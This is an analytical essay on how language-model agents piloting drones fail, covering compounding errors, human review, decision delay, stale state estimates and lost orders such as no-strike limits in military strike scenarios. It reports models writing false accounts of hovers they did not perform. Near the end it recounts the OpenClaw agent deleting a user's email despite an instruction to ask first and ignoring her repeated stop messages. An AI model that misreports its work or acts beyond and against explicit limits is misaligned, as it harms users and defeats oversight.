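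Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since shown that a curve of this kind can't establish that the risk falls. Suppose a drone's step accuracy is 99.9% on calm days and 95% on windy ones, with half its flights on each. The average risk of failure on the first step is about 2.6%. After 20 steps, most of the windy flights have failed, and the average risk among the surviving flights is only 1.4%, although the risk on each individual flight never changed. A mixture of easy and hard software tasks has the same effect.

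Repeated runs of the same task can avoid this problem. If the risk of failure is constant, two separate successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the two separate successes are more likely, the risk must be higher in the second hour of a long run than in a fresh first hour. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model whose risk clearly fell. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, including o3 and GPT-5, the risk appeared to rise.

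This is the best evidence so far that errors compound by more than simple multiplication, but it holds only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. We can't tell from METR's data whether that is true, and longer tasks may just be harder per minute. In the newer release, the clear rise disappears for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao keeps only the tasks with measured human times.

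### Steps that hardly matter

Another objection to $p^n$ is that it treats every step as equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this objection about tokens. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and they propose one error rate for these key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. With $m$ key tokens among $n$, the chance of a correct output becomes

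$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^m \, (1-e_{\text{other}})^{n-m}$$

If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of success is 37%, but if only 10 of them carry that risk and the rest carry none, it is 90%. If the number of key decisions stops growing at some point, adding more steps after that does not lower the chance of success. Arbuzov and colleagues based this argument on other researchers' findings and did not fit curves to test it. Their argument is also about tokens, which are much smaller than steps in a mission.

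Part of the idea still applies to uncrewed vehicles, because some errors, such as a wrong turn, matter far more than a failure in a redundant position check, which has no consequences. How much this helps depends on the mission. A larger survey needs more legs, so the number of key decisions grows with its length. A longer drive to Fury's first waypoint might add very few key decisions, but the mission would still depend on one drone identifying the right truck.

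Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps in two tests of tool use. For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, recovery at that rate would raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to only 44%, assuming that recoveries are independent.

### How much a human reviewer can recover

A person can do better than that, at least on paper. Suppose that a reviewer examines the mission after every $k$ steps, and catches and repairs a share $c$ of the segments that contain an error. A segment goes wrong with probability $1-p^k$ and is still wrong after the review with probability $(1-c)(1-p^k)$. The mission has $n/k$ segments, and the chance that all of them end up right is

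$$\left[1-(1-c)(1-p^k)\right]^{n/k}$$

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on a 100-step mission, and a reviewer checks each 10-step segment and repairs 90% of the faulty ones. Each segment has a 9.6% chance of containing an error before the review and about a 1% chance afterwards, so the mission succeeds 91% of the time. If the reviewer repairs only half of the faulty segments, the success rate drops to 61%.

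The same formula gives a rough measure of how much predictability a loop costs. If the same model gives a single output and the same reviewer checks it, the result is wrong about once in 1,000 tries. The reviewed 100-step mission fails about 92 times in 1,000, and the unreviewed one about 634 times. (The single output does much less work, of course, but this is the trade an operator makes when handing over a whole mission.)

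With $c$ fixed at 0.9, the formula gives no reason to review often. A single review at the end produces 94% success, slightly better than ten reviews along the way, because one review can repair several errors together. The case for short segments therefore depends on $c$ being higher when there is less to examine, and on reviewing errors while they can still be repaired.

There is some evidence for the first of these, although it comes from automated reviewers. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that existing automated methods identified the critical error in 35% to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the accuracy of models acting as judges at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the test used only the longest quarter of runs. Neither result measures how often people catch errors. But if a reviewer repaired half of the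 faulty ten-step segments and only 15% of faulty hundred-step runs, reviewing every ten steps would give 61% success, compared with 46% for one review at the end.

To reach 90%, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the model. In a log of the model's messages, "corner one reached" looks the same whether or not it is true, so the reviewer has to compare it with telemetry, video or a map. Even this comparison will not expose a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the model, such as when both take an ambiguous order to mean the wrong field.

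The reviewer also needs time. At the speeds that Ramos Silva and Burke measured for large models, ten decisions take between about 7 and 31 seconds, plus the time the vehicle spends moving. That may be manageable for one drone. With a dozen drones deciding at full speed, a new segment would arrive every half second to two and a half seconds. An operator could not usefully review segments at that rate, so $c$ would probably be close to zero.

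Reviewers can also introduce errors. The formula assumes that they leave correct segments alone, but an operator who misreads a map may replace a correct route with a wrong one. If that happens to 2% of the correct segments, success in the 91% example falls to 76%.

After an error, the operator has to correct the model's record as well as the vehicle's state. If the operator flies a drone back to the right corner but leaves the false report in the context window, the model may continue from that report, as Qwen3-8B continued from its altered count. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that models answering without reasoning would also make more mistakes afterwards.

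And some errors leave nothing to repair. If one of Fury's drones blows up the wrong truck, $c$ is zero in any later review.

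## A ten-second hover: decision delay and outdated plans

The calculations so far ignore when a decision arrives and count only whether it is right. On a moving vehicle, a decision must also arrive in time, and language models are poor at timing even ten seconds.

Ramos Silva and Burke measured this in 2026 with the simplest mission in their DroneServer trials, which was to take off, hold steady "for about ten seconds" and land. They timed each hover on the server's clock, from the end of the climb to the model's next command. In 110 simulated flights, the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3. Only 26 were within two seconds of the target, while 53 lasted less than eight seconds and 31 lasted more than twelve.

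None of the nine real flights came within two seconds of the requested hover time. On four of them, the model was told only to hover for ten seconds, and the drone hovered for 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. On the other five, the model was told to keep rereading telemetry until the time had passed. All five hovers ran long, and one lasted 41.3 seconds instead of five.

The scoring checked the altitude and the landing but not the duration, so all 110 simulated flights still counted as successes. The success rate therefore could not show errors in duration.

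### Counting checks instead of seconds

A model with no clock can let time pass only by making another tool call. If it makes $k$ status checks, and each takes a decision time $d$ plus a tool-call time $c$, the hover lasts roughly

$$T \approx k\,(d + c)$$

The model chooses $k$ without having the values of $d$ or $c$, and both vary. A position request took about 0.13 seconds on the real ArduPilot drone and 1.13 seconds on the PX4 one, so the same model checked every 1.0 seconds on the ArduPilot drone and every 2.2 seconds on the PX4 drone. Ten checks would produce a hover of ten seconds on the ArduPilot drone and 22 seconds on the PX4 drone.

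The choice of model affected hover time more than the choice of autopilot. Median hovers in simulation ranged from 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 18.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5, while the medians for the two autopilots differed by only 0.2 seconds. In nine cases, the message announcing a ten-second wait also contained the command that ended it, so no time could pass between them.

Some models then reported hovers of about ten seconds that had lasted only 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke trace these false reports to a tool called `hold_position`. Its one-line description suggests a pause, but the call only sets the drone's current position as its target and returns immediately. The misleading description led the models to put false statements in their own records of the mission.

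Most of the delay comes from the model, since even the large models reached directly through their providers typically took longer to decide than a tool call took to run. Models reached through a broker, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers, took 1.4 to 22.2 seconds to decide. A faster model therefore reduces delay more than a faster radio link does, at least when the link carries only short commands and telemetry.

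A hover of the wrong length did no harm in these trials, but a missed deadline can end a mission. On the real aircraft, the shortest time from the start of a decision to the end of the resulting action was about 1.9 seconds with ArduPilot and 4.6 seconds with PX4. Rewording the order can't make the model meet a shorter deadline than that. Ramos Silva and Burke found that models met a minimum duration in all five flights where the order told them to check telemetry to pass the time, but missed the deadline in both flights that had one.

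DeepSeek v4-pro, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, had the most trouble. Its task was to pick a random direction, fly one metre that way and land. The ArduPilot drone had a heat problem that left only a short window for the flight, and the model's three attempts on it all failed. In one, the model sent the correct command to move, but the server rejected it because the drone had sunk and landed by itself 0.67 seconds earlier. On the fourth attempt, with the PX4 drone, a watchdog program cancelled the launch because the drone was still on the ground 40 seconds after the go-ahead. Its fifth attempt succeeded.

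### How a plan goes stale

The model bases each decision on the world as it was at the last observation. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ travels a distance of $vt$ during a total delay of $t$. At 15 metres a second, it travels 75 metres in five seconds.

The table applies this to the delays that Ramos Silva and Burke measured and to those in *SkySim* (2026), where a language model plans for a simulated swarm.

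| Source of the decision | Typical delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, reached directly | 0.65 to 3.05 seconds | 10 to 46 metres |
| Models reached through a broker | 1.4 to 22.2 seconds | 21 to 333 metres |
| Small models on a laptop | 14.5 to 35.3 seconds | 218 to 530 metres |
| Swarm planner in *SkySim* | 34 to 50 seconds | 510 to 750 metres |

Even a slow vehicle can travel too far during a decision delay. The real flights had a speed limit of 2 metres a second, at which a drone covers about 9 metres in 4.6 seconds. The cage was only about 6 metres across, so the model could not have been relied on to stop a drone before it reached the net.

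Suppose a drone is following a road at 15 metres a second, and its camera shows a crossing 60 metres ahead. The model correctly decides to turn left there. If the decision takes five seconds and the command is simply "turn left", the drone turns 15 metres past the crossing, perhaps into a building. The command "fly to the crossing, then turn left" would instead bring the drone back to the crossing before it turned.

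The drone's own movement is easier to correct for because telemetry records it. In *UAV-Flow++* (2026), a drone sends images to a computer on the ground and receives short sequences of waypoints. The system calculates these waypoints from the drone's position when it took the image, so the first few may be out of date when they arrive. It compensates by matching the sequence to the drone's current progress. This correction can't recover the position of a truck that turned off the road in the meantime.

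A constant delay can make errors grow, even though each new decision starts from a newer observation, if the model keeps issuing corrections relative to the drone's current position. Suppose a drone is 10 metres left of its track, and the model orders it 10 metres to the right, which it flies at 2 metres a second. Two seconds later the model reads that 6 metres remain, but it takes another two seconds to order a 6-metre move. By then the drone has only 2 metres to go, so it ends up 4 metres too far right. A second correction of the same kind could send it too far left.

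*DrivingBench* (2026) measured the effect of delay on a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while a model decided what to do if it still had a command to carry out. The median time from the previous tool call to a new motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. By the time the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 metres since the camera took the last image Astra received. Models could replace a command that was still running, but Astra did so only 4 times in 30 and Fable never did.

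### Better decisions from older information

A model can often improve a decision by reasoning for longer, but the information behind the decision gets older as it reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek models on three computer games that kept running while the models chose their moves. To remove the effect of hardware differences, Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, so a game advanced one step each time the model generated a set number of them.

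One agent reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a plan of several moves. Its average score was 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. In the game Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent planned, then hit a wall because the plan was made for its old position. A second agent, which had to answer within each step, kept up with the game, but its score dropped from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones.

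Combining the two approaches worked better. One model planned continuously while another chose each move using the latest game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning. The pair scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest levels.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 games and simulated web tasks, with the clock either running or paused while the model reasoned. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort increased its success rate from 42% to 58% with the clock paused, but reduced it from 16% to 8% with the clock running.

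Under time pressure, more reasoning can help or hurt, depending on the model. When Tang and colleagues assigned every model the same delay per token, higher effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. Jev 1.13, a model built for quick decisions, answered in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Astra, the best result.

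These were screen tasks in which the models received one image a second, so the percentages are little guide to success rates in flight. Some evidence from drones is similar, though. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the fastest model took 0.70 seconds on average but did not complete missions reliably. A system that took 4 to 7 seconds succeeded on blurred markers that defeated conventional image processing, helped by a backtracking method that allowed for the delay.

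The right balance between speed and answer quality depends on the task. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes software that chooses a model's size and numerical precision according to the time available, sometimes accepting worse answers to get them sooner. The software improved the win rate in the fighting game Street Fighter by up to 80%.

Training can also reduce how much performance an agent loses to the time it spends reasoning. Most agents train on tasks that pause while they reason. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on games that kept running. When Snake advanced every 200 tokens, the model scored 0.16 after ordinary training and 0.56 after training on the running game. Inserting each new game state into the model's reasoning as it arrived raised the score to 0.94.

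At 50 tokens per step, those two changes brought the score only to 0.60. It rose to 0.85 when Schneider and colleagues also began training at a slow pace and gradually sped the game up. At the same speed, the fully trained model scored 0.60 on a version of Snake left out of training. A drone pilot trained this way might also do less well on an unfamiliar mission.

### A small model aboard or a large one far away

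A model aboard the vehicle does not need a radio link, but it has to fit on a small computer. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the case against the link. At about 100 kilobits a second, a drone's field radio would need 8 seconds to send one small image, and a remote model would take a few seconds more to answer. In ten seconds a drone moves 10 metres at walking pace, or 150 metres at 15 metres a second. (Their image was a fairly large file for its dimensions, so stronger compression would shorten the wait.)

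Cai and colleagues instead ran a model with half a billion parameters on the drone's computer, where it answered in about 0.8 seconds. The model only judged what kind of obstacle was ahead and how much room to leave, and a conventional planner flew the drone. In simulated landings among moving people, the planner succeeded 34% of the time without a language model. Adding the small model's unaided advice lowered success to 6%, but success rose to 96% when the software supplied the model with relevant safety notes and restricted the form of its answers.

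Whether the onboard model is faster depends on the connection. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) ran the same small model onboard and remotely. On a poor mobile connection it took 2.77 seconds onboard and 3.87 seconds remotely, but on a good one it took 2.73 seconds onboard and 0.77 seconds remotely. They did not measure accuracy, and they did not test a much larger model remotely, although being able to run one is the main advantage of a data centre.

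In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes on mapping and exploration tasks for ground and aerial robots. GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 succeeded 13.5% of the time. After training on plans GPT-4o had written, the small model reached 92%. It was also more than a second faster than GPT-4o when the researchers added delays typical of a satellite link.

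The small model can work without a network, but its success rate is six percentage points lower, and the gap grows over a long mission. By the simple formula, ten such tasks in a row would all succeed 82% of the time with GPT-4o and 43% with the small model.

Engineers also have to measure the delay on the computer the drone will carry. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports that the same model file ran 12 to 17 times slower on a drone's computer than on a Mac, and gave some different answers. Three of the four specialised decision models tested never answered a question on the drone's computer.

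A vehicle can also use both, as in *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), where local software flew a simulated drone and could call a remote model to choose a recovery move. In difficult scenarios, the local software alone succeeded in 2 of 40 runs. It succeeded in 38 when it called the model only if a learned rule predicted a benefit, and in 39 when it used a hand-written rule instead.

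Calling the model at regular intervals produced only 25 successes. Park and colleagues counted a run as failed if the remote service failed, which happened nine times with regular calls, so the result is weaker evidence against frequent calls than it first appears. Still, calling a remote service more often does create more chances for it to fail.

### Leaving the timing to software

The simplest remedy is to put a timestamp in every telemetry reply, which Ramos Silva and Burke plan to do. A model could then calculate how long its checks took, instead of estimating it, and how old a reported position was. The timestamps still would not show how long its next decision would take.

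They also plan a wait function that runs in code, and their trials accidentally tested one. In four simulated flights, a model timed the hover by calling a tool that waits up to ten seconds for a status message. Five of the six calls lasted 10.01 seconds, almost exactly the time requested. But the model's decision time added to the wait, so these hovers were among the longest of the 110. A single command to hover for ten seconds and then land would avoid the extra delay, because the model would not have to decide anything in between.

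Plans can also carry an expiry time, after which the vehicle stops following them. *DrivingBench* used expiring motion commands, so a slow decision left the car standing instead of driving on an old instruction. But the car's steering responded more slowly from a standstill, taking 4.0 seconds to complete most of a change of direction, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. An aeroplane that needs forward speed to stay up can't stop, so it would need a different fallback, such as circling.

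*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) applies the idea to a ground robot whose onboard model can take most of a minute to answer. A deadline limits how long the robot may follow its current plan while waiting. One version sets the limit for each question according to how long the robot can continue before it must brake. When the answer arrives, conventional software builds a new route and checks its clearance from walls and the predicted positions of pedestrians before the robot switches to it. This check can catch a route that has become blocked, but it would pass a clear route to the wrong destination.

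Conventional software has to handle anything that needs a faster response than the model can give. In *SkySim*, a local safety filter runs 20 times a second while the swarm waits for its plan. The filter protects the drones from collisions but does not update the plan. On every real flight with an onboard log in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, the autopilot switched off the motors 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command to do so arrived.

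## Losing track of position, targets and progress

A slow decision relies on information that is seconds old. On a longer mission, the model also has to keep track, for minutes at a time, of where the vehicle is, where its targets have gone and how much of the job is done. It can never look these up directly. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow written instructions, distinguishes the true state of the world, which no agent can observe in full, from the partial observations that sensors deliver. A state estimate is the agent's best current guess at the true state, and it drifts when its error grows.

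### A truck last seen two minutes ago

Engineers usually keep such an estimate in a tracking filter, a program that stores a value together with its likely error. Between observations, the filter predicts the new value from a rule for how the object moves, and the likely error grows. When a new observation arrives, the filter combines it with the prediction, giving more weight to whichever is more certain, and the likely error shrinks.

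Suppose a drone's camera sees a red truck pass a crossing, heading east at 5 metres a second. The measured position has a standard error of 10 metres, meaning that it is within 10 metres of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and the speed has a standard error of 1 metre a second. Trees then hide the truck. If it holds a steady speed, the standard error of its position along the road after $t$ seconds, in metres, is

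$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{10^2 + (1 \times t)^2}$$

After two minutes, the filter places the truck 600 metres east of the crossing, with a standard error of about 120 metres. One new sighting as accurate as the first would bring the standard error back down to about 10 metres, because the filter would give that sighting more than 99% of the weight.

The drone uses the 120 metres to decide how much road to search, but the figure is reliable only if the truck has kept a steady speed. A truck that turned round as soon as it disappeared would now be 1,200 metres from the prediction, ten times the stated error. Engineers allow for turns and stops by making the estimated error grow faster, but they have to guess how much faster.

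A language-model agent keeps a target's last known position as text in its context window, for example "red truck at the crossing, heading east". Two minutes later the text is unchanged and looks as certain as a sentence added a second ago. A good model may well infer that the truck has moved, but it has to think to check, find out how much time has passed and work out a new search area. A tracking filter does all of this automatically. If the model simply sends the drone back to the crossing, the truck will probably be 600 metres away.

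The written account has the advantage that it can hold facts the filter has no variable for. If the truck was slowing beside a car park, a model that recorded this might search the car park, while the filter predicted a position far down the road.

### Ten models fly a drone

Models that work from a drone's camera images can lose track of things even on short flights. Park, Lee and colleagues tested ten such models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (September 2026). At each step, the model received the current image, an order such as "go to the black SUV" and a list of its last five actions. It could fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or signal that it had arrived.

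In the four tasks, the target started either in view or behind the drone, and was either still or moving. Moving targets were slow, at 0.3 metres a second outdoors. Each model flew 80 simulated single-drone episodes twice, for 160 runs. A run succeeded if, within five minutes, the model declared arrival with the target in view and no more than 5 metres away (2.5 metres indoors).

| Model | Success, still targets | Success, moving targets | Success, all runs | Came within range | Declarations per run |
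|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77.5% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 2.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2% | 63.8% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 40.0% | 46.2% | 51.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.5% | 26.2% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 39.4 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, retrained for drones | 35.0% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 63.1% | 0.5 |
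| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.8% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 0.5 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 0.0 |

The last column reveals many wrong declarations that the success rates do not reflect. Because a correct declaration ended the run, each run had at most one. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 39 declarations per run, about 99% of them wrong. Even for GPT-5, which made the fewest declarations of the four leading models, more than 60% were wrong. Some wrong declarations may have been near misses, since one made from 6 metres away was counted the same as one made from 16 metres away. The test let the model carry on after a wrong declaration, but a real mission would probably move on to its next stage, which would make success rates lower than those in the table.

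In one run, the retrained Cosmos model declared arrival 16.2 metres from its target, with the target out of view, and it never came within range. Small models also failed to declare arrival when they were within range. Qwen3.5-9B was within range from the seventh step of one run but never declared arrival in 83 steps. Qwen3.5-2B, sent to find a cyclist, came within 1.7 metres without declaring arrival, then drifted away and ran out of time 11 metres away.

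Some of the models that failed silently may have recognised that they had arrived but lost track of the instruction to declare it. That rule was in the standing instructions, and Park, Lee and colleagues found that models which scored well on a separate test of following such instructions were also much better at declaring that they had arrived once they had.

On a small real drone, with five flights per task, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded on nine of ten flights to still targets and none of ten to moving ones. Much of that gap is due to the model's slow decisions, to which the video and command links added further delay. The retrained Cosmos model took 0.6 seconds to decide and succeeded on half of its flights to moving targets.

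Giving the models more memory did not reliably help. When the researchers added the images from the last five steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash's overall success fell from 64% to 49%. Across the nine models without drone training, success on moving targets fell from 29% to 22%. Only the retrained model clearly gained, rising from 31% to 44%. The old images also slowed most of the models, so delay, rather than confusion about which image was current, may explain part of the loss.

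### Incomplete surveys and poor snapshots

Mapping a field requires an agent to remember much more of its progress than reaching one object does. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with short orders that imply several stages, such as "inspect the building on the left". The best model completed about 65% of the stages on average. All the models tested were small vision-language-action models trained on the benchmark's own flights, so the results don't transfer directly to general models such as GPT-5.

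In mapping and inspection tasks, the model π0 sometimes lost track of its progress and left parts of the area uncovered, stopped early or repeated the same stretch. Guo, Chen and colleagues show examples of this but don't count them. A likely reason is that the models received only the first image of the flight and the current one, which would make it hard to tell the fourth pass over a field from the seventh.

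One weak model completed 12% of stages, while a version of it with built-in memory completed 55%. But a grid of images from the last 20 or 50 metres of flight made results worse, as extra images did for five of the ten models in the September tests. Step-by-step orders helped more consistently. They raised the model π0.5 from 62% to 78%, presumably because they listed the stages that the model would otherwise have had to infer.

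Conventional software can maintain the estimate instead, but the plan then depends on what that software detects. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, June 2026) describes a drone system whose object detector and depth camera produce timestamped snapshots of the scene. A language model reads the latest snapshots and writes the whole plan in one call, and ordinary code carries it out. The code calls the model again only if a tool reports a failure.

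Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that a run of poor snapshots can produce a poor plan that no lower level of the system corrects. Each command in such a plan may succeed, so no tool reports a failure and the model never re-examines the scene. The same happens if the plan is good but the target then moves. In the truck example, the drone would fly to the stored coordinate, report success and find an empty road. Their system marks doubtful depth readings, and the planner avoids acting on them, but a long run of doubtful readings leaves the planner with almost nothing to plan from. They tested 108 orders in simulation but do not report how often any of these problems occurred.

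### Old facts that stay in the text

None of these drone tests isolates the mistake of treating an old sighting as a current one. In the September tests, the model's input contained no two-minute-old sightings. The evidence for that mistake comes from text tasks, so applying it to drones is an inference.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long records in which the same facts changed repeatedly. In the hardest test, a log listed 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 numbered slots, and the model had to say what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures hit a length limit. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state directly. By the simple formula for compounding, GPT-5.6 Sol's score corresponds to about 99.93% accuracy per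 operation, so an error rate of about 0.07% per operation is enough to make most final answers wrong in a log of this length.

Simpler updates were much easier. GPT-5 made no mistakes in 36 questions about a value that had changed 256 times, while the older GPT-4o gave an outdated value in 32 of them. Tracking a drone's own position resembles this easier test, because each telemetry reply gives the current position. Tracking a target can be more like the parcel log, since the model may have to work out the target's position from scattered sightings, some of which are useful only when combined.

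The wording of a mission log could matter too. Qwen2.5-7B was much more likely to give an outdated answer if the text repeated the old value near the question, even when the text explicitly labeled it as historical. GPT-4o did not make this mistake in the same comparison. A status note such as "truck was earlier at the crossing" might therefore make a weak model more likely to go back there.

Studies of models' internal workings suggest why old facts persist. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that the models it examined gather the relevant facts when a question arrives, rather than updating a picture of the world as they read. A tracking filter instead folds each observation into one current estimate and discards the old estimate. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models in conversations where a user changed a request, such as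 a booking detail. Both the old and the new value continued to influence the answers. Four turns after the change, four of the models relied more on the old mention than on the new one, and none still relied more on the new one.

Timestamps would help a model notice that a sighting is old, but probably only to a limited extent. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked 18 models whether to reuse an earlier tool result or call the tool again, and compared their choices with people's. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, including when people judged the old result still good enough.

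The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they roughly judged elapsed time by the number of turns. If drone agents do the same, a sighting followed by ten quick status checks would seem older to them than one followed by a single two-minute wait. The weakness may be temporary, since these were conversations with 2025 models. Cheng and colleagues also greatly improved small models by training them further on such choices.

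### Keeping the state outside the model

The perfect scores with the final state suggest keeping the state in a separate estimator that the model can query with a tool call. For the truck, the reply might be "predicted 600 metres east of the crossing, standard error 120 metres, last seen 120 seconds ago". A similar program could record which strips of a field the camera has covered. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a related design in which each drone's software stores lasting information outside the prompt and selects a limited part of it for each call to the model.

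More elaborate memory does not always improve a drone agent's performance. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Yet Effective Agent for Open-World Aerial Object Search*, built an agent with no lasting map. Before the agent can approach or stop at an object, a model has to find that object in the current images without seeing any history. The agent found its target in 41.6% of simulated searches, compared with 23.8% for the best earlier system, which kept a spatial memory. With a smaller model, it succeeded in 38.7% of searches, compared with 21.6% for a map-based system using the same model. In tests with a limit of 40 decisions, extending the agent's history from four rounds to eight lowered its success rate slightly, from 32.9% to 31.4%.

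Taking a fresh look works well for finding a single object, because the agent has to see the target before it stops and so can't be misled by an outdated map. But a drone could not tell from a fresh look which buildings it had already searched. The agent does keep a short written summary of the places it has inspected, and Hao and colleagues suggest adding a lightweight memory for covering larger areas.

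An accurate estimate also does not help if the model ignores or misreads it. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fought 54 simulated battles in which each side saw only what its own units could detect. Every turn, the game gave the model its current view, along with the enemy buildings it had seen earlier and the turn when each was last seen. Even so, about 3% of the 5,258 actions were illegal because of what Ricci classes as errors about visibility or game state. Most of these involved squares outside the model's view or units it did not have, and 14 were attacks on squares with no valid enemy target. The game discarded these attacks, but a real weapon sent to an empty location would still detonate.

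Linking a description to the right object is the hardest part to hand over to conventional software. In *Fly0* (2026), a model picks out the goal, and conventional software stores it as a point in space and flies there. Storing the point prevents the goal from drifting, but it also preserves the error if the model chose the wrong object. *Fly0* treats turning words into a reliable point as the central challenge. In the March tests, π0 sometimes flew a sensible path around the wrong landmark. Rechecking the object against the description can correct such an error. In one of the September runs, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 was approaching the wrong car when it paused to reason, detected that the car did not match the description, and went on to find the right one.

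A tracking filter can make a mistaken match worse by reducing the estimated error. For example, after two minutes without a sighting, a drone might see a red truck 150 metres beyond the target's predicted position. If the standard error is 120 metres, that distance is within the expected range, so the filter accepts the sighting and reduces the standard error to about 10 metres. If this is a different red truck, the position estimate is now wrong, yet its standard error is far smaller than before. Longer gaps between sightings make this mistake more likely because the standard error grows and more trucks fit the prediction.

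Hao and colleagues' agent would not carry such a mistake forward, because it judges every candidate afresh and gives it a new label at each step. For the same reason, it can confirm that a truck is red but not that it is the same truck that passed the crossing.

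## Losing track of orders and no-strike limits

A language model that loses track of an order cannot recover it by observing its surroundings. A drone can look again for a truck it has lost sight of, and telemetry keeps correcting its record of its own position. But if a commander puts a building off limits at the start of a mission, the restriction may exist only as a sentence in the model's context window.

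A no-strike list names places and objects that a military must not attack because the law of war or the military's own rules protect them. Typical entries are hospitals, schools and places of worship. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how a military may use force.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to find a rocket launcher in a village and prepare a strike, but not to strike within 200 metres of the clinic. The drone could fail to follow this order in several ways. Context compaction may produce a summary that covers the streets already searched but omits the clinic. The limit may stay in the context, but the model may give it less weight than fifty newer messages about urgency. A summary may change "prepare a strike" to "strike". Or the model may keep the full order but fail to recognise the long white building in its camera image as the clinic. Perfect memory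 for orders would not prevent this last error, which is the same matching problem that made π0 circle the wrong landmark.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that an agent had deleted her email after she told it to ask first. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model manage a user's email and calendar. In a 23 February post, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she had asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

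Yue's screenshot shows OpenClaw running commands to bin everything that was older than 15 February and not on its keep list. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three messages telling it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down the software.

The only evidence that compaction was the cause is Yue's own diagnosis, and she was not sure of all of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. The summary that replaced her instruction would help settle the question, but neither Willison nor Windows Central reproduces it or names the model. Accounts also differ on the damage. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, Gizmodo reports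 an entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

When Yue asked about it afterwards, OpenClaw replied that it had violated her instruction. Her question may have put the instruction back in the context window, so the reply doesn't show that the instruction was there during the deletions.

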